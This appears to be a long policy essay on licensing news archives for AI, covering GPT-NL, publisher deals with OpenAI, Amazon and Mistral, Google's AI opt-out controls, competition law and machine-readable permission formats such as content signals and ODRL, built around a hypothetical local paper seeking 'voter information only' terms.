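The Dutch project keeps closer control of its model. TNO, an applied research organisation, is building GPT-NL with SURF, an IT cooperative for education and research, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. In July 2025 the members of NDP Nieuwsmedia, the commercial news publishers' trade association, agreed to supply much of their archives, and the news agency ANP joined them. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) put the contribution at more than 20 billion tokens (words and word fragments) from over 30 national and regional titles. TNO expected this to double the project's supply of high-quality Dutch text.

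TNO designed the model for tasks such as summarising, simplifying and extracting information from documents, but that doesn't in itself forbid other uses. Restricting access is a stronger control. According to TNO's *GPT‑NL* project page, the source code is open but the weights are available only under a controlled licence, so that TNO knows who has the model and can tell users about changes, for instance after a publisher withdraws its data. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reported that organisations get the weights on request, at a price meant to recover running costs.

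A licensor that deals with applicants individually could ask what the model is for and refuse the consultancy. But none of the project's public descriptions mentions a ban on campaign work, and the project has always aimed to sell to companies as well as public bodies.

TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) describes the first five trials, which began in February 2026. One uses GPT-NL to answer questions to Gem, a chatbot that nearly 30 municipalities run and that held almost 70,000 conversations in 2024. Another tests whether it can help civil servants write clearer letters about matters such as debts and benefits. A third compares it with a commercial model in a digital assistant for government information. The Forensic Institute is fine-tuning it to classify evidence, and TNO wants to use it on confidential documents. TNO planned a wider release, including access for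 researchers, for the second half of 2026. In November, TNO announced a newsroom test with DPG Media, one of the publishers that supplied articles.

The trials show that a public use isn't always a civic one. Gem could well help someone vote, but sorting evidence for criminal investigations has little to do with helping people take part in public life. Some reporters might object to that use more strongly than to a commercial chatbot. The publishers agreed to a model that public bodies can adapt to their own work, so its uses vary as widely as that work does.

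The project does treat research and business differently, but through price. UKB (2025), the consortium of Dutch university libraries, says its assignment is to offer the model to companies and give it free to non-commercial users such as university researchers. UKB's copyright working group concluded that because companies would also get the model, its training fell under Article 4 of the EU copyright directive, the general text and data mining exception that rights holders can opt out of, not the research exception in Article 3. A public developer that wants the stronger research privilege therefore can't just add commercial customers later. The reasoning seems sound, and it matters for anyone who hopes to fund a civic model by selling it.

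SURF asked universities for texts from their repositories, and the library directors declared that they had no objection to some of this use. In the same advice, the working group urged them to withdraw that declaration for everything outside the public domain, because students, researchers and publishers own most of the copyrights. A newspaper has the same problem with articles whose freelance authors kept their rights.

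To address publishers' fears, the project added technical measures against extracting articles from the model, and it removes or anonymises personal data before training. TNO originally planned to let suppliers join and leave at any time, but found that it couldn't retrain the model each time one left. If a publisher leaves now, TNO either tries to keep that publisher's content out of the model's output or continues paying until it launches a new version. In its progress report, TNO writes that it wants to avoid making suppliers feel they can never leave.

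Paying a publisher that has left makes sense if its complaint was about money, but it does much less if the publisher left because it disliked how somebody was using the model.

Suppliers can also join the Content Board, a consortium that gives them a voice in the model's future. This might be more useful than any single contract clause, because a board can object to uses that nobody foresaw when the contract was written. How much it can do depends on whether it can block a customer, and the public descriptions don't mention that power.

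### Did the Dutch project need permission?

Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), by Paul Keller, argues that GPT-NL gave up most of the training data that Article 4 already allowed it to use. The project uses only texts it has positive permission to use, and avoids the open web and even Wikipedia.

Keller thinks this made the model worse. He compares intermediate test results for GPT-NL with those of Apertus, a Swiss public model trained on the open web, excluding sites that had opted out. Apertus did better on all four Dutch tests, although the version he used was smaller and had no particular focus on Dutch. It scored about 41 on factual knowledge, while GPT-NL barely beat random guessing. Keller concedes that this isn't a controlled experiment, since the models differ in other ways and TNO had not finished adjusting GPT-NL. The gap still seems too large to ignore. A model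 that weak on facts shouldn't answer residents' questions from memory, though it might acceptably rephrase a document it is given.

The legal part of the criticism has become stronger since Keller wrote. The Advocate General's opinion of November 2026 also treats training as generally covered by Article 4, although UKB had noted that the Spanish and Portuguese governments disagreed. But the criticism applies much more to the open web than to the newspapers. A publisher can opt out, and a crawler has no lawful access to decades of articles behind a paywall. For those articles, the agreement with NDP Nieuwsmedia probably provided something that the exception would not have.

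The people behind GPT-NL defend it mainly on grounds of fairness and trust. Selmar Smit of TNO admitted in an interview, *Founder GPT-NL* (Vels, 2025), that he was aiming for the level of GPT-3.5, then already a few years old, but he expected large customers to close the quality gap by fine-tuning the model for their own tasks. He argued that companies and governments were relying on models that broke European rules, and that if regulators enforced those rules, GPT-NL would be nearly alone on the Dutch market. Stefan Heijdendael of NDP Nieuwsmedia said that its members spent €400 million a year on journalists' salaries, and that technology companies' products shouldn't replace the news organisations that pay those salaries.

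Payment is the weaker part of the Dutch arrangement. Publishers receive nothing in advance, and suppliers together get half of the net licence revenue once the model earns any, which Keller describes as potentially "50% of next to nothing". In Norway the fee is fixed, and the journalists' union is among the organisations that Kopinor represents. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* reports that the Dutch authors' union says it is still unclear whether and how the journalists who wrote the articles will be paid.

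Keller would replace licensing for training with a levy on the revenue of every commercial model that learned from public information. Large developers would have to pay even if they would never sign a deal like the Dutch one, but publishers would lose the right to refuse. The *Courier* might then receive a little money because the consultancy's persuasion model had learned from its archive, but it could not prevent that use. Keller accepts this for training, while leaving publishers free to license their articles exclusively for use when a system answers a question. This arrangement is better for the *Courier* than it first sounds, since that later stage is where it had some prospect of controlling use anyway.

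### What commercial deals disclose

Neither the Norwegian nor the Dutch publishers got a public partner to limit use to civic purposes, and commercial partners have even less reason to agree to such a limit. AI companies have separate arrangements for voting data and election results, but their general news licences divide the material by title, product, age and technique.

News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Times* of London, signed with OpenAI in May 2024. The companies announced that OpenAI could show current and archived articles from a list of named titles in its answers and use them to "enhance its products". The deal did not cover News Corp's other businesses. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's technology, and that new articles would not appear in ChatGPT immediately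 after publication. That restriction is much milder than Norway's one-year delay.

The *New York Times* was already suing OpenAI when it licensed its work to Amazon in May 2025. The deal covers the newspaper, its cooking site and *The Athletic*, a sports publication. Amazon may show summaries and short excerpts in products such as its voice assistant Alexa, with links to the *Times*, and may train its own models on the articles. The *Times* called these "Amazon's proprietary foundation models", which seems to exclude the models by other companies that Amazon sells through its cloud business. *The Wall Street Journal* reported a price of $20 million to $25 million a year.

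Agence France-Presse (AFP), the French news agency, made a narrower deal with the French company Mistral in January 2025. Mistral's chatbot can draw on AFP's text stories going back to 1983, but Mistral may not train its models on them. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, described the service as a module that the company could disconnect. The deal is almost purely retrieval-only, which gives AFP a way out because Mistral loses access to the stories when the deal ends.

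The Associated Press licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI in 2023, and in January 2025 it agreed to supply Google's Gemini with a feed of current news. An archive is most useful for training and a live feed for answering users' questions, so a publisher's choice of material partly determines how it is used. A publisher that supplies only a live feed should still say in the contract that the company may not save the articles for training later.

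Small publishers rarely negotiate terms like these for themselves. The News/Media Alliance, the main American trade association for news publishers, offers its members a ready-made licence through its *AI Licensing Program*, which lets them license their text to ProRata, a company whose answer engine, Gist.ai, credits the sources it uses. ProRata pays publishers half of the engine's revenue, divided using its own technology for tracing which articles contributed to an answer. The licence also covers that technology, and the engine can appear on other companies' sites.

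Each publisher signs its own contract with ProRata, but the Alliance says the agreement cannot be altered. If the *Courier* wanted to add a "no campaign use" term, it would have to negotiate with ProRata directly or stay out.

| Deal | What the publisher supplies | Training | AI answers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | Current and archived articles from named titles | Not spelled out beyond "enhance its products" | Yes | Reportedly more than $250 million over five years |
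| *New York Times* and Amazon | The newspaper, its cooking site and *The Athletic* | Yes, for Amazon's own models | Summaries and short excerpts | Reportedly $20 million to $25 million a year |
| AFP and Mistral | Text stories since 1983 | No | Yes | Undisclosed |
| News/Media Alliance members and ProRata | Text | Not mentioned in the public description | Yes | Half of the answer engine's revenue |

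Companies seem happiest to announce terms that require credit. When the German publisher Axel Springer signed with OpenAI in December 2023, the two companies promised that ChatGPT's answers would name the source and link to the full article, even if it was behind a paywall. The deal also allowed OpenAI to train on the publisher's articles. Credit helps the publisher and lets voters check the original, but it doesn't restrict who gets the answer.

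None of these public terms depends on the user's purpose. A consultant who asks ChatGPT about a candidate's record has the same access to News Corp's journalism as an undecided voter. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 do forbid political campaigning and lobbying, but OpenAI can change them. Unless a publisher's contract says otherwise, the publisher can't enforce those policies and probably won't hear about breaches. A publisher in the *Courier*'s position could ask for a clause that obliges the developer to keep such a policy in force and to report how often it suspends campaign accounts. That would be less work for the developer than a separate rule for each newspaper, so it might be easier to get.

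Private contracts may already contain terms like that. No party to a large bilateral deal appears to have published its contract, and outsiders know most of the prices only because somebody told a reporter or because a listed company had to explain its revenue. *Adweek*, for example, worked out from remarks to investors that OpenAI was paying Dotdash Meredith, the publisher of *People*, at least $16 million a year. Even the Alliance's standard licence is confidential, and members have to request a copy. The Norwegian agreement is unusual because anyone can read all 24 sections, including the price, and check whether the library is keeping its promises.

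Secrecy makes a purpose limit harder to enforce. If the *Courier* licensed its coverage "for voter information only" in a confidential contract, neither a resident who received a suspicious message nor an engineer at the AI company would know that a rule had been broken. Only the *Courier* would be likely to complain, and it would seldom see the evidence.

### Use restrictions in open models

Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, resemble the Norwegian licence but do try to limit social purposes. They let people use, change and share a model but forbid a list of harmful uses. A group of lawyers and researchers popularised them in 2022. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under one, and Stability AI used another for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Daniel McDuff and colleagues counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories with such licences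 by the end of 2023.

Norway's NB-License defines a derived model in almost the same words as the Stable Diffusion licence, and under both, anyone who shares the model must impose the same restrictions on the next person. The licences differ in whom the restrictions protect. The Stable Diffusion licence forbids, among other things, using the model to harass people, to give medical advice, or to spread verifiably false information in order to harm others. The *Courier* wants rules of this kind, which concern the purpose of a use or its effect on people outside the contract.

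They would not help it much against the consultancy, because the consultancy's message about the moved polling place is true. A licensor could fill that gap with a clause against campaign messages, which the RAIL approach allows. A licensor could also permit only civic uses, but users would then have the same dispute over what counts as civic that the *Courier* had when it tried to write "voter information only".

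The enforcement record is poor. In a 2024 article, Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley examined the terms that AI companies attach to models and their output. They found many open violations, and although companies had suspended accounts, they found no model maker that had sought damages or a court order. They doubt that many of the terms would hold up in an American court, because model weights are produced automatically and may not have a human author. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, breaking a licence condition isn't copyright infringement, and the licence is only a contract with whoever accepted it.

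That problem affects the Norwegian library too, wherever courts take the same view of weights. The newspapers are in a slightly stronger position because they undoubtedly own copyright in most of their articles. If a model stored recognisable parts of those articles, as the Munich court found that OpenAI's models had done with song lyrics, a publisher could sue for copyright infringement even if the defendant had never signed the licence. A copyright claim wouldn't help against a model that had learned only local grievances and turns of phrase.

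A licensor that learns of a breach may still be unable to stop it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama model, although Meta's policy banned military use. Meta called the use unauthorised, but the model was already on the researchers' computers and Meta had no account to suspend. Anyone enforcing a ban on campaign use of an open model would face much the same problem, and would also have to discover the breach before election day.

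## Whether publishers can afford to refuse one use

The terms of a licence also depend on whether the publisher can afford to refuse a deal. Axel Springer, which later licensed its journalism to OpenAI, found in 2014 that it couldn't afford to refuse Google. A new German law let publishers charge search engines for showing text from their articles, so the company stopped Google from displaying previews and pictures from four of its websites. After two weeks, it reported that visits from Google's search results had fallen by almost 40 percent and visits from Google News by almost 80 percent. It then let Google use the material for free.

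The *Courier* would face a similar choice if the commercial chatbot it wants to refuse belonged to Google.

### One crawler, several uses

Googlebot, Google's main crawler, collects pages for the search index. Google uses the same pages for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and for AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of search. *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, cites an estimate that Googlebot made about half of all crawler visits to websites in May 2025.

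Until June 2026, publishers couldn't leave Google's AI features without damaging their ordinary search listings. Digiday's *'The net is tightening' on AI scraping* described how a publisher could refuse training through the Google-Extended label in robots.txt and still find its articles in live AI answers. Blocking Googlebot would have stopped that, but would also have removed the publisher from search. A trade association told the CMA that Microsoft and OpenAI already run separate crawlers.

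Google began testing a new setting in Britain in June and had released it to all site owners worldwide by 1 September, according to *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026). The setting joined several older controls. The table uses Google's term "grounding", which means basing an answer on retrieved pages.

| Control | What the publisher withdraws | What continues |
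|---|---|---|
| Search generative AI control, a setting in Google's Search Console | Links and grounding in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Discover, Google's news feed | Ordinary search results, and training |
| Google-Extended | Training of Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI | Ordinary search results, AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| "Nosnippet" tag | Text in AI Overviews and in ordinary search previews | The plain search listing |
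| "Noindex" tag | The page's whole presence in Google Search | Crawling, since Google must fetch the page to read the tag |

A site stays in Google's AI search features unless it opts out. Google's *Search generative AI control* warns that if a site leaves, material from other sites will still be there and "may appear similar to yours".

The new setting can also apply to one section of a website. If its voting guide had its own directory, the *Courier* could keep the guide in AI Overviews and withdraw everything else, though this would limit use by content rather than by purpose.

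If the *Courier* used Google-Extended to refuse Google's chatbot, it could accidentally cut off the election authority too. Vertex AI is a Google service on which other organisations build AI products, and those products can ground their answers in Google Search. If the authority built its voter assistant this way, the assistant would lose the *Courier*'s articles, and the paper would have to send them to the authority directly.

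### What leaving would cost

When one publisher leaves AI Overviews, the summaries usually stay. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people search for news about the county election. Ten follow a link to the *Courier*, a local paper, in Google's summary, and 40 click on the paper's ordinary search result. If only the *Courier* withdraws, Google can write the summary from a television station's website, and the paper keeps the 40 visitors but loses the 10. If every local outlet withdrew and Google had nothing to summarise, perhaps 150 people would visit the *Courier*. Every outlet might therefore gain if they all left together, but an outlet that left alone would lose visitors.

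The *Courier* has more power over questions that only its reporters have investigated, such as why the council really moved a polling place. If it withdrew its article, Google might have no summary to show, or only the council's version.

Publishers that opt out of Google's AI search features could also lose ordinary news links. Google's Top Stories carousel, a row of news links, now sometimes appears inside AI Overview. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* (2026) reports that NewzDash, a company that tracks news visibility, found the carousel inside the AI Overview in 15.5 percent of the American trending-news results where it saw one. NewzDash's founder expects Google's new opt-out setting to remove publishers that use it from those carousels. Google had not confirmed this, and NewzDash gave no sample size.

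Publishers have also lacked the data to work out what they would lose. Google's first reports on its AI features showed how often a page appeared but not how often anyone clicked. Google added clicks on 1 December 2026, according to *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026). A newspaper can now fill in the 10 in the invented example, but it still has to guess the 150.

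Before Google released the setting, competition researchers Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies argued that an opt-out would be ineffective because it wouldn't protect publishers' business models or give them a meaningful choice. (Davies was a software engineer at Google until 2022.) They seem right about a publisher that opts out alone and whose stories are easy to find elsewhere.

### Strong in point 235, weak in point 227

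The Advocate General was more optimistic in his opinion on the Hungarian publisher's case against Google. In point 235 he reasoned that chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately, so publishers that can block scrapers and sue over answers that recognisably copy their articles would be in a "strong bargaining position". But in point 227, where he rejected Google's argument about consent, he noted that blocking Google's shared bots may affect how a website appears in search results.

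Schrepel thinks point 227 undermines point 235. Economists judge a bargaining position by each side's outside option, or what it can do if talks fail. A publisher that blocks the bots risks losing the search engine that brings it most of its readers, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another. Schrepel counted 34 claims about the market in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced. None cites a competition authority, although the French, German, Spanish and British authorities and the European Commission have examined dealings between Google and the press since 2020.

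Google's controls weaken part of this criticism. A publisher can use Google-Extended to refuse the Gemini app, the chatbot in the case, without blocking Googlebot, although the CMA found publishers unsure how the label works in practice. The new setting lets a publisher refuse AI Overviews in the same way, but the publisher loses links. Schrepel's point about replacement still holds, and probably matters more, since Google can do without the *Courier* far more easily than the *Courier* can do without Google.

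### France, Britain and the European Commission

France provides the best evidence of what publishers do when they have a legal right to refuse a company they depend on. After France adopted the press publishers' right in 2019, Google said it would stop showing previews of articles unless publishers let it do so for free. Most agreed. Search engines, mainly Google, supplied between 26 and 90 percent of the visits that 32 press titles received through links from other sites. In April 2020 the French competition authority found that Google had probably abused its dominant position and ordered it to negotiate payment in good faith. In 2021 the authority fined Google €500 million for disobeying.

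Google then made binding commitments, which the authority accepted in June 2022 for five years. In March 2024 the authority fined it another €250 million for breaking some of them. Google had trained Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, on press articles without telling the publishers. Until it introduced Google-Extended in September 2023, it had also given them no way to refuse Bard without affecting how their articles appeared in its other services. The commitments remain in force, but they mainly help publishers get paid and do less for a paper that wants to refuse.

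In Britain, the CMA designated Google in October 2025 as having strategic market status in search, which lets the regulator set rules for the company. The CMA found that publishers had too little choice or information about how their search content was used in AI, and that AI answers credited them poorly. Its decision of 3 June 2026 requires Google to let publishers withhold content from training and from grounding. Google must also credit sources clearly and give publishers figures on appearances and clicks. It may not rank publishers lower in search results, in Britain or elsewhere, for withholding content. The rule also protects foreign publishers when Google shows their content to British users.

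The BBC, the *Financial Times* and the Guardian's owner asked for separate controls over training, fine-tuning and grounding, because those uses serve different purposes. Other news organisations wanted to accept AI Overviews but refuse AI Mode. Google objected that publishers could free-ride by accepting grounding for the traffic while refusing the training that makes the products possible. The CMA rejected these requests because it feared that more controls would make the choice too complicated, and it had seen no evidence that it needed them to achieve its aim.

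The CMA also considered making Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. It thought this would work about as well as better controls but cost more, since a second crawler would have to cover the whole web. Officials would still have to check what Google did with the pages internally. That reasoning matters for purpose limits on news, because with a separate crawler a publisher can see why a company collected a page but can't be sure how the company later uses it.

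The British rule also has a gap. Google can't pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may use that site's articles if they appear in an open-source dataset. The CMA allows this because anyone may use such datasets.

Some publishers told the CMA that they would feel unable to opt out because AI Overviews are so prominent. The CMA replied that the rule would help correct the imbalance in bargaining power, and promised to bring forward work on fair payment if necessary. The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gives Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, and three more months to add controls for single pages.

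The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. It suspects that Google used publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them properly or giving them a real chance to refuse, and that Google gave itself access that rival AI developers lack (SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025)). The Commission has not confirmed these suspicions or imposed a remedy, and it has no legal deadline to finish.

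That case now includes the new setting. The Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about the setting, with answers due on 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). In October, five French publisher groups added evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). A fine could reach 10 percent of Google's worldwide annual revenue, but it would matter more to the *Courier* whether the Commission demanded finer controls than the CMA did.

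### Who gets a deal

A publisher could afford to refuse one company if others were paying it. The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, studied who gets AI licensing deals. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), written by one of the study's two authors, summarises it.

Large AI companies sign confidential deals with famous publishers, usually those able to sue. More than a dozen intermediaries, such as TollBit and ProRata, block bots, run marketplaces where AI companies pay per use, or share revenue with publishers. Local papers, regional broadcasters, and ethnic and non-English-language media are "effectively absent" from the market, although losing them would do the greatest civic harm, according to the study.

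Even a signed deal may not protect a publisher's traffic for long. At first, publishers with deals got noticeably more clicks from AI products than publishers without them. By the last quarter of 2025, that advantage had nearly disappeared, as click-through rates from AI systems fell six-fold.

Brookings gives no figures for what intermediaries keep, but warns that their rates will be hard to change once they become normal. One publicly known example is ProRata, which keeps half of its answer engine's revenue. The start-ups could also end up owned by the companies they protect publishers from. Microsoft and Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, already run their own marketplaces.

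Brookings still thinks publishers have more bargaining power than they tend to use, because AI systems need a steady supply of good reporting. This may be true of publishers as a group, but it doesn't help a county newspaper negotiating alone. The essay favours a licence set by law, with rates fixed by a regulator and a right to opt out. Without that right, the *Courier* would have to let the consultancy use its reporting in return for royalties.

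### Refusing together

The *Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the *Telegraph*, the BBC and Sky News launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026. By October more than 40 new members had joined, including the *New York Times*, *The Economist* and *The Atlantic*, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026). SPUR wants fair payment and common licensing standards, including a technical standard for reporting how AI systems use articles.

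Common standards don't solve the problem in the invented example, where publishers gain only if they all leave at once. To do that, they would have to agree to refuse, and an agreement between rivals not to sell can break competition law. In 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers. The cooperative's rules barred members from selling news to non-members and let them obstruct local competitors who wanted to join. The Court rejected its press freedom defence.

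A good cause doesn't necessarily help either. In 1990 the Supreme Court condemned a boycott by about 100 Washington lawyers who defended poor clients and refused new cases until the city raised their fees. It has protected a political boycott by Black residents of a Mississippi county who stopped buying from white merchants in the 1960s, but they were customers demanding equal treatment. Newspapers that agreed never to supply campaign consultancies would fall somewhere between these cases, because their motive would look political but they would still be competitors withholding a product.

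Collective licensing is legally safer than a joint refusal to license. In 1979 the US Supreme Court held that blanket music licences were not automatically illegal, partly because composers could still license their songs individually. European and British law also restrict boycotts by competitors, though both can allow agreements that give consumers a fair share of the benefits. SPUR could probably publish a model clause that bans campaign use and let each member decide alone whether to adopt it. An agreement among members not to license to anyone who rejected the clause would be much riskier.

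### A small paper with one licence to give

The *Courier* can grant its civic licence on its own. The authority wants the articles, and the licence doesn't affect the paper's place in Google. The paper could also charge a small fee. Digiday reports that the *Financial Times*, *The Economist* and the Associated Press already sell feeds to companies that run private AI systems. The *Courier*'s licence would be a small, local version of those deals.

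The paper loses no readers by refusing the consultancy either, because the consultancy doesn't send it any. The difficulty in that case is finding out what the consultancy does with the archive.

Refusing one use is most expensive when the company also runs the main search engine, and the loss depends on how people reach the *Courier*. A paper whose subscribers open its app or its morning email can give up AI Overviews without losing much revenue. A free site that relies on advertising and search visits may not be able to afford that, especially in the weeks before an election, when the most people are searching. If the *Courier* withdrew its voting guide, Google would still answer residents' questions, possibly from a worse source, so a paper that cares mainly about informing voters has a reason to leave the guide in and withdraw the rest.

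## Machine-readable permissions and what crawlers do with them

The *Courier* can use a Google-only setting to leave its voting guide in Google's summaries and withdraw everything else. To reach other companies, it has to publish its terms in a format their crawlers can read. Several groups have designed such formats. Nearly all of these formats classify uses by technique, so a publisher can refuse training but has no standard term for election-related uses.

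### What each format can express

The oldest format, robots.txt, dates from 1994 and became an internet standard in 2022. Its rules apply to named crawlers, not to uses, so a publisher that wants to refuse training must identify the bots that collect pages for it and refuse each one by name. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, added suggested bot names to version 2.0 of its opt-out guidelines.

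Newer formats name the use itself. Cloudflare introduced content signals in September 2025 as an extra line in robots.txt. This one accepts search and refuses training:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

A third signal, `ai-input`, covers feeding a page to a model so that it can answer a question. Omitting it, as here, neither grants nor refuses permission.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a vocabulary that doesn't belong to one company. The latest draft is by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*. (Paul Keller also wrote the criticism of GPT-NL.) Under that draft, a publisher that wanted to appear in search results but refused generative AI would write:

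```
train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y
```

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which publishers and internet companies including Reddit launched in 2025, can attach a fee and a link to legal terms to each permission. TDMRep comes from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. Publishers can use it to reserve text and data mining rights and to link to a policy in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a general language for writing permissions. CC signals, from Creative Commons, set out what an AI developer should give back for using a collection.

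| Format | Version | Category names | Sorts uses by | Can it carry "voter information only"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Internet standard, 2022 | None, only `Allow` and `Disallow` | Name of the crawler | No |
| TDMRep with ODRL | TDMRep 2024, ODRL 2.2 (2018) | `tdm-reservation`, `tdm-policy`; a policy can add `purpose` | Mining as a whole, then whatever the policy adds | Yes, if the publisher defines the term |
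| IETF AI Preferences | Draft 08, September 2026 | `train-ai`, `ai-use`, `search` | Technique | No |
| RSL | 1.0, December 2025 | Uses: `all`, `ai-all`, `ai-train`, `ai-input`, `ai-index`, `search`. Users: `commercial`, `non-commercial`, `education`, `government`, `personal` | Technique and kind of user | Only in the linked legal terms |
| Content signals | September 2025 | `search`, `ai-input`, `ai-train` | Technique | No |
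| CC signals | First draft, June 2025 | Credit, Direct Contribution, Ecosystem Contribution, Open | What the developer gives back | No |

RSL's list of users resembles the rule "public bodies and universities only", which sorted all four of the *Courier*'s requests correctly. The list has the same weakness, because a technology company that builds the authority's assistant is both a commercial user and a government contractor.

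More detailed categories don't necessarily separate civic uses from other uses. Hutiri and colleagues describe a proposed file called ai.txt, which distinguishes actions such as clipping, rephrasing, transcribing and translating. But a consultancy and volunteers who help blind residents might both want to rephrase the same article.

### The four requests under the IETF draft

The IETF draft suits the *Courier*'s problem better than its three categories suggest. Keller and Thomson define AI training as changing the learned parameters of a generative model, excluding models that only do non-generative work such as classification. If the *Courier* publishes the line above, refusing everything except search, the refusal covers the consultancy's persuasion model because that model writes messages. The university can still train its model, which only sorts articles by topic, even if the underlying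 model could write.

The `ai-use` category covers giving an article to a generative model as input, so the *Courier* has refused both the commercial chatbot and the authority's assistant. But under the draft, a specific agreement should override a general signal, so the paper can license the authority separately. One line of text and one contract would then match the paper's wishes in all four cases, whereas the earlier rule about technique, "retrieval but not training", matched them in only two.

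The draft has gaps that matter for elections. Its `ai-use` category excludes text that users supply themselves, so it doesn't cover a volunteer who pastes the voting guide into a chatbot and asks for a version to read aloud, or a consultant who pastes in an interview and asks for an attack leaflet. The working group hasn't settled what happens when the user supplies only the article's web address.

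When two statements about an article conflict, the stricter one applies. If the *Courier* allows training but its web host refuses it, software that follows the draft will record a refusal. Another passage, which the group may still delete, would require developers to pass on publishers' preferences with any model they distribute. The consultancy would then learn the *Courier*'s preferences when it downloaded the university's model, but it would still have the model.

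The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group in January 2025 and hoped to finish by that September. When it asked participants for final comments, the response was "not one we anticipated", according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). The IETF's *AI Preferences Working Group Materials* show that by March 2026 the group had cut many contentious terms, but some participants still worried that refusing training would make sites lose their place in search results. The September 2026 draft includes a warning that it doesn't represent a consensus. A companion draft explains how to attach preferences to web pages, and the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page listed a version of it as expired.

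The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01* (2026) record an April debate about whether the group should consider people's reasons for training on content. One participant, Timid Robot Zehta of Creative Commons, had proposed adding protected uses to the vocabulary (Zehta (2026), in *AIPREF Vocabulary Exclusions*). Protected uses would presumably limit what a publisher's refusal covers, so they could protect a civic use without letting each newspaper decide what counts as civic. That version of the proposal expired in October 2026.

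### Writing the *Courier*'s rule

The IETF syntax allows extra parameters after each answer, so the *Courier* might try to add its purpose there. But software must ignore any parameter it doesn't recognise. A crawler would read `ai-use=y;purpose=voter-information` as a plain yes, and the commercial chatbot could use everything. It would read `ai-use=n;except=voter-information` as a plain no, which does less damage because the paper can still license the uses it wants.

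ODRL has a proper place for a purpose, so it is the most expressive of the formats. The *Courier* would set `tdm-reservation` to 1, which reserves all mining, and link to a policy like this one, simplified by leaving out the full identifiers:

```
{
  "@type": "Offer",
  "assigner": "courier:newspaper",
  "permission": [{
    "target": "courier:election-coverage",
    "action": "tdm:mine",
    "constraint": [{
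      "leftOperand": "purpose",
      "operator": "eq",
      "rightOperand": "courier:voter-information"
    }]
  }]
}
```

The policy permits mining of the election coverage if the purpose equals "voter information". ODRL can compare two labels but can't verify what a user is actually doing, and the *Courier* made up this label. TDMRep's own vocabulary separates only research from other purposes. A shared term would be more useful, and the IPTC, which already maintains a version of ODRL for news, could plausibly define one. The IPTC would have to decide whether a true but hostile message about a councillor counts as information.

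Several parties would then have to act on the policy. The crawler would have to follow the link rather than stop at the reservation. Whoever assembles the dataset would have to store the policy with each article, even though cleaning often removes such notices. The operator of the finished product would have to state the product's purpose and check it against the policy before using an article. The election authority could do that easily, the operator of a general chatbot couldn't, and the consultancy could simply call its messages voter information.

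A machine-readable permission would help volunteers most, because they would know at once that they may use the content. Under individual licences, they have to write to the newspaper and wait for an answer. For everybody else, the permission adds little to a signed contract. Courts have treated such signals as notices that don't block access, and in Europe a reservation of rights that crawlers can't interpret may have no legal effect.

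Hardly any crawler would have a reason to support the policy either. In the October 2026 crawl, Lawenda found TDMRep files with an opt-out on 1 to 173 domains in each of the five countries. TDMRep was the main mechanism for at most 1.73 percent of opt-outs in any country.

### Who sets the signals

Researchers first counted robots.txt rules to see how much of the web was restricting AI. Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute found that 48 percent of the top news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the websites behind three AI training datasets. They found restrictive rules on 26.5 percent of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, compared with 3.4 percent of a random sample. These counts don't show whether a site's owner chose the rule.

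Lawenda compared each site's robots.txt with the templates that hosting companies and shop platforms supply, and looked for identical files on different sites. Of the 3.4 million sites that responded, 45,837 (about 1.3 percent) opted out of AI training. The share ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic.

Most of the Czech opt-outs came from one company, Shoptet, a platform for online shops that writes its customers' robots.txt files. Its default settings allow search, refuse training and leave AI answers open. Archived files from 25 shops show that the refusal appeared in 23 of them between August and September 2026. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall to 0.84 percent. Platform defaults account for 78 percent of opt-outs in the Czech Republic and 71 percent in Slovakia, but only 15 to 20 percent in Poland, Hungary and Germany.

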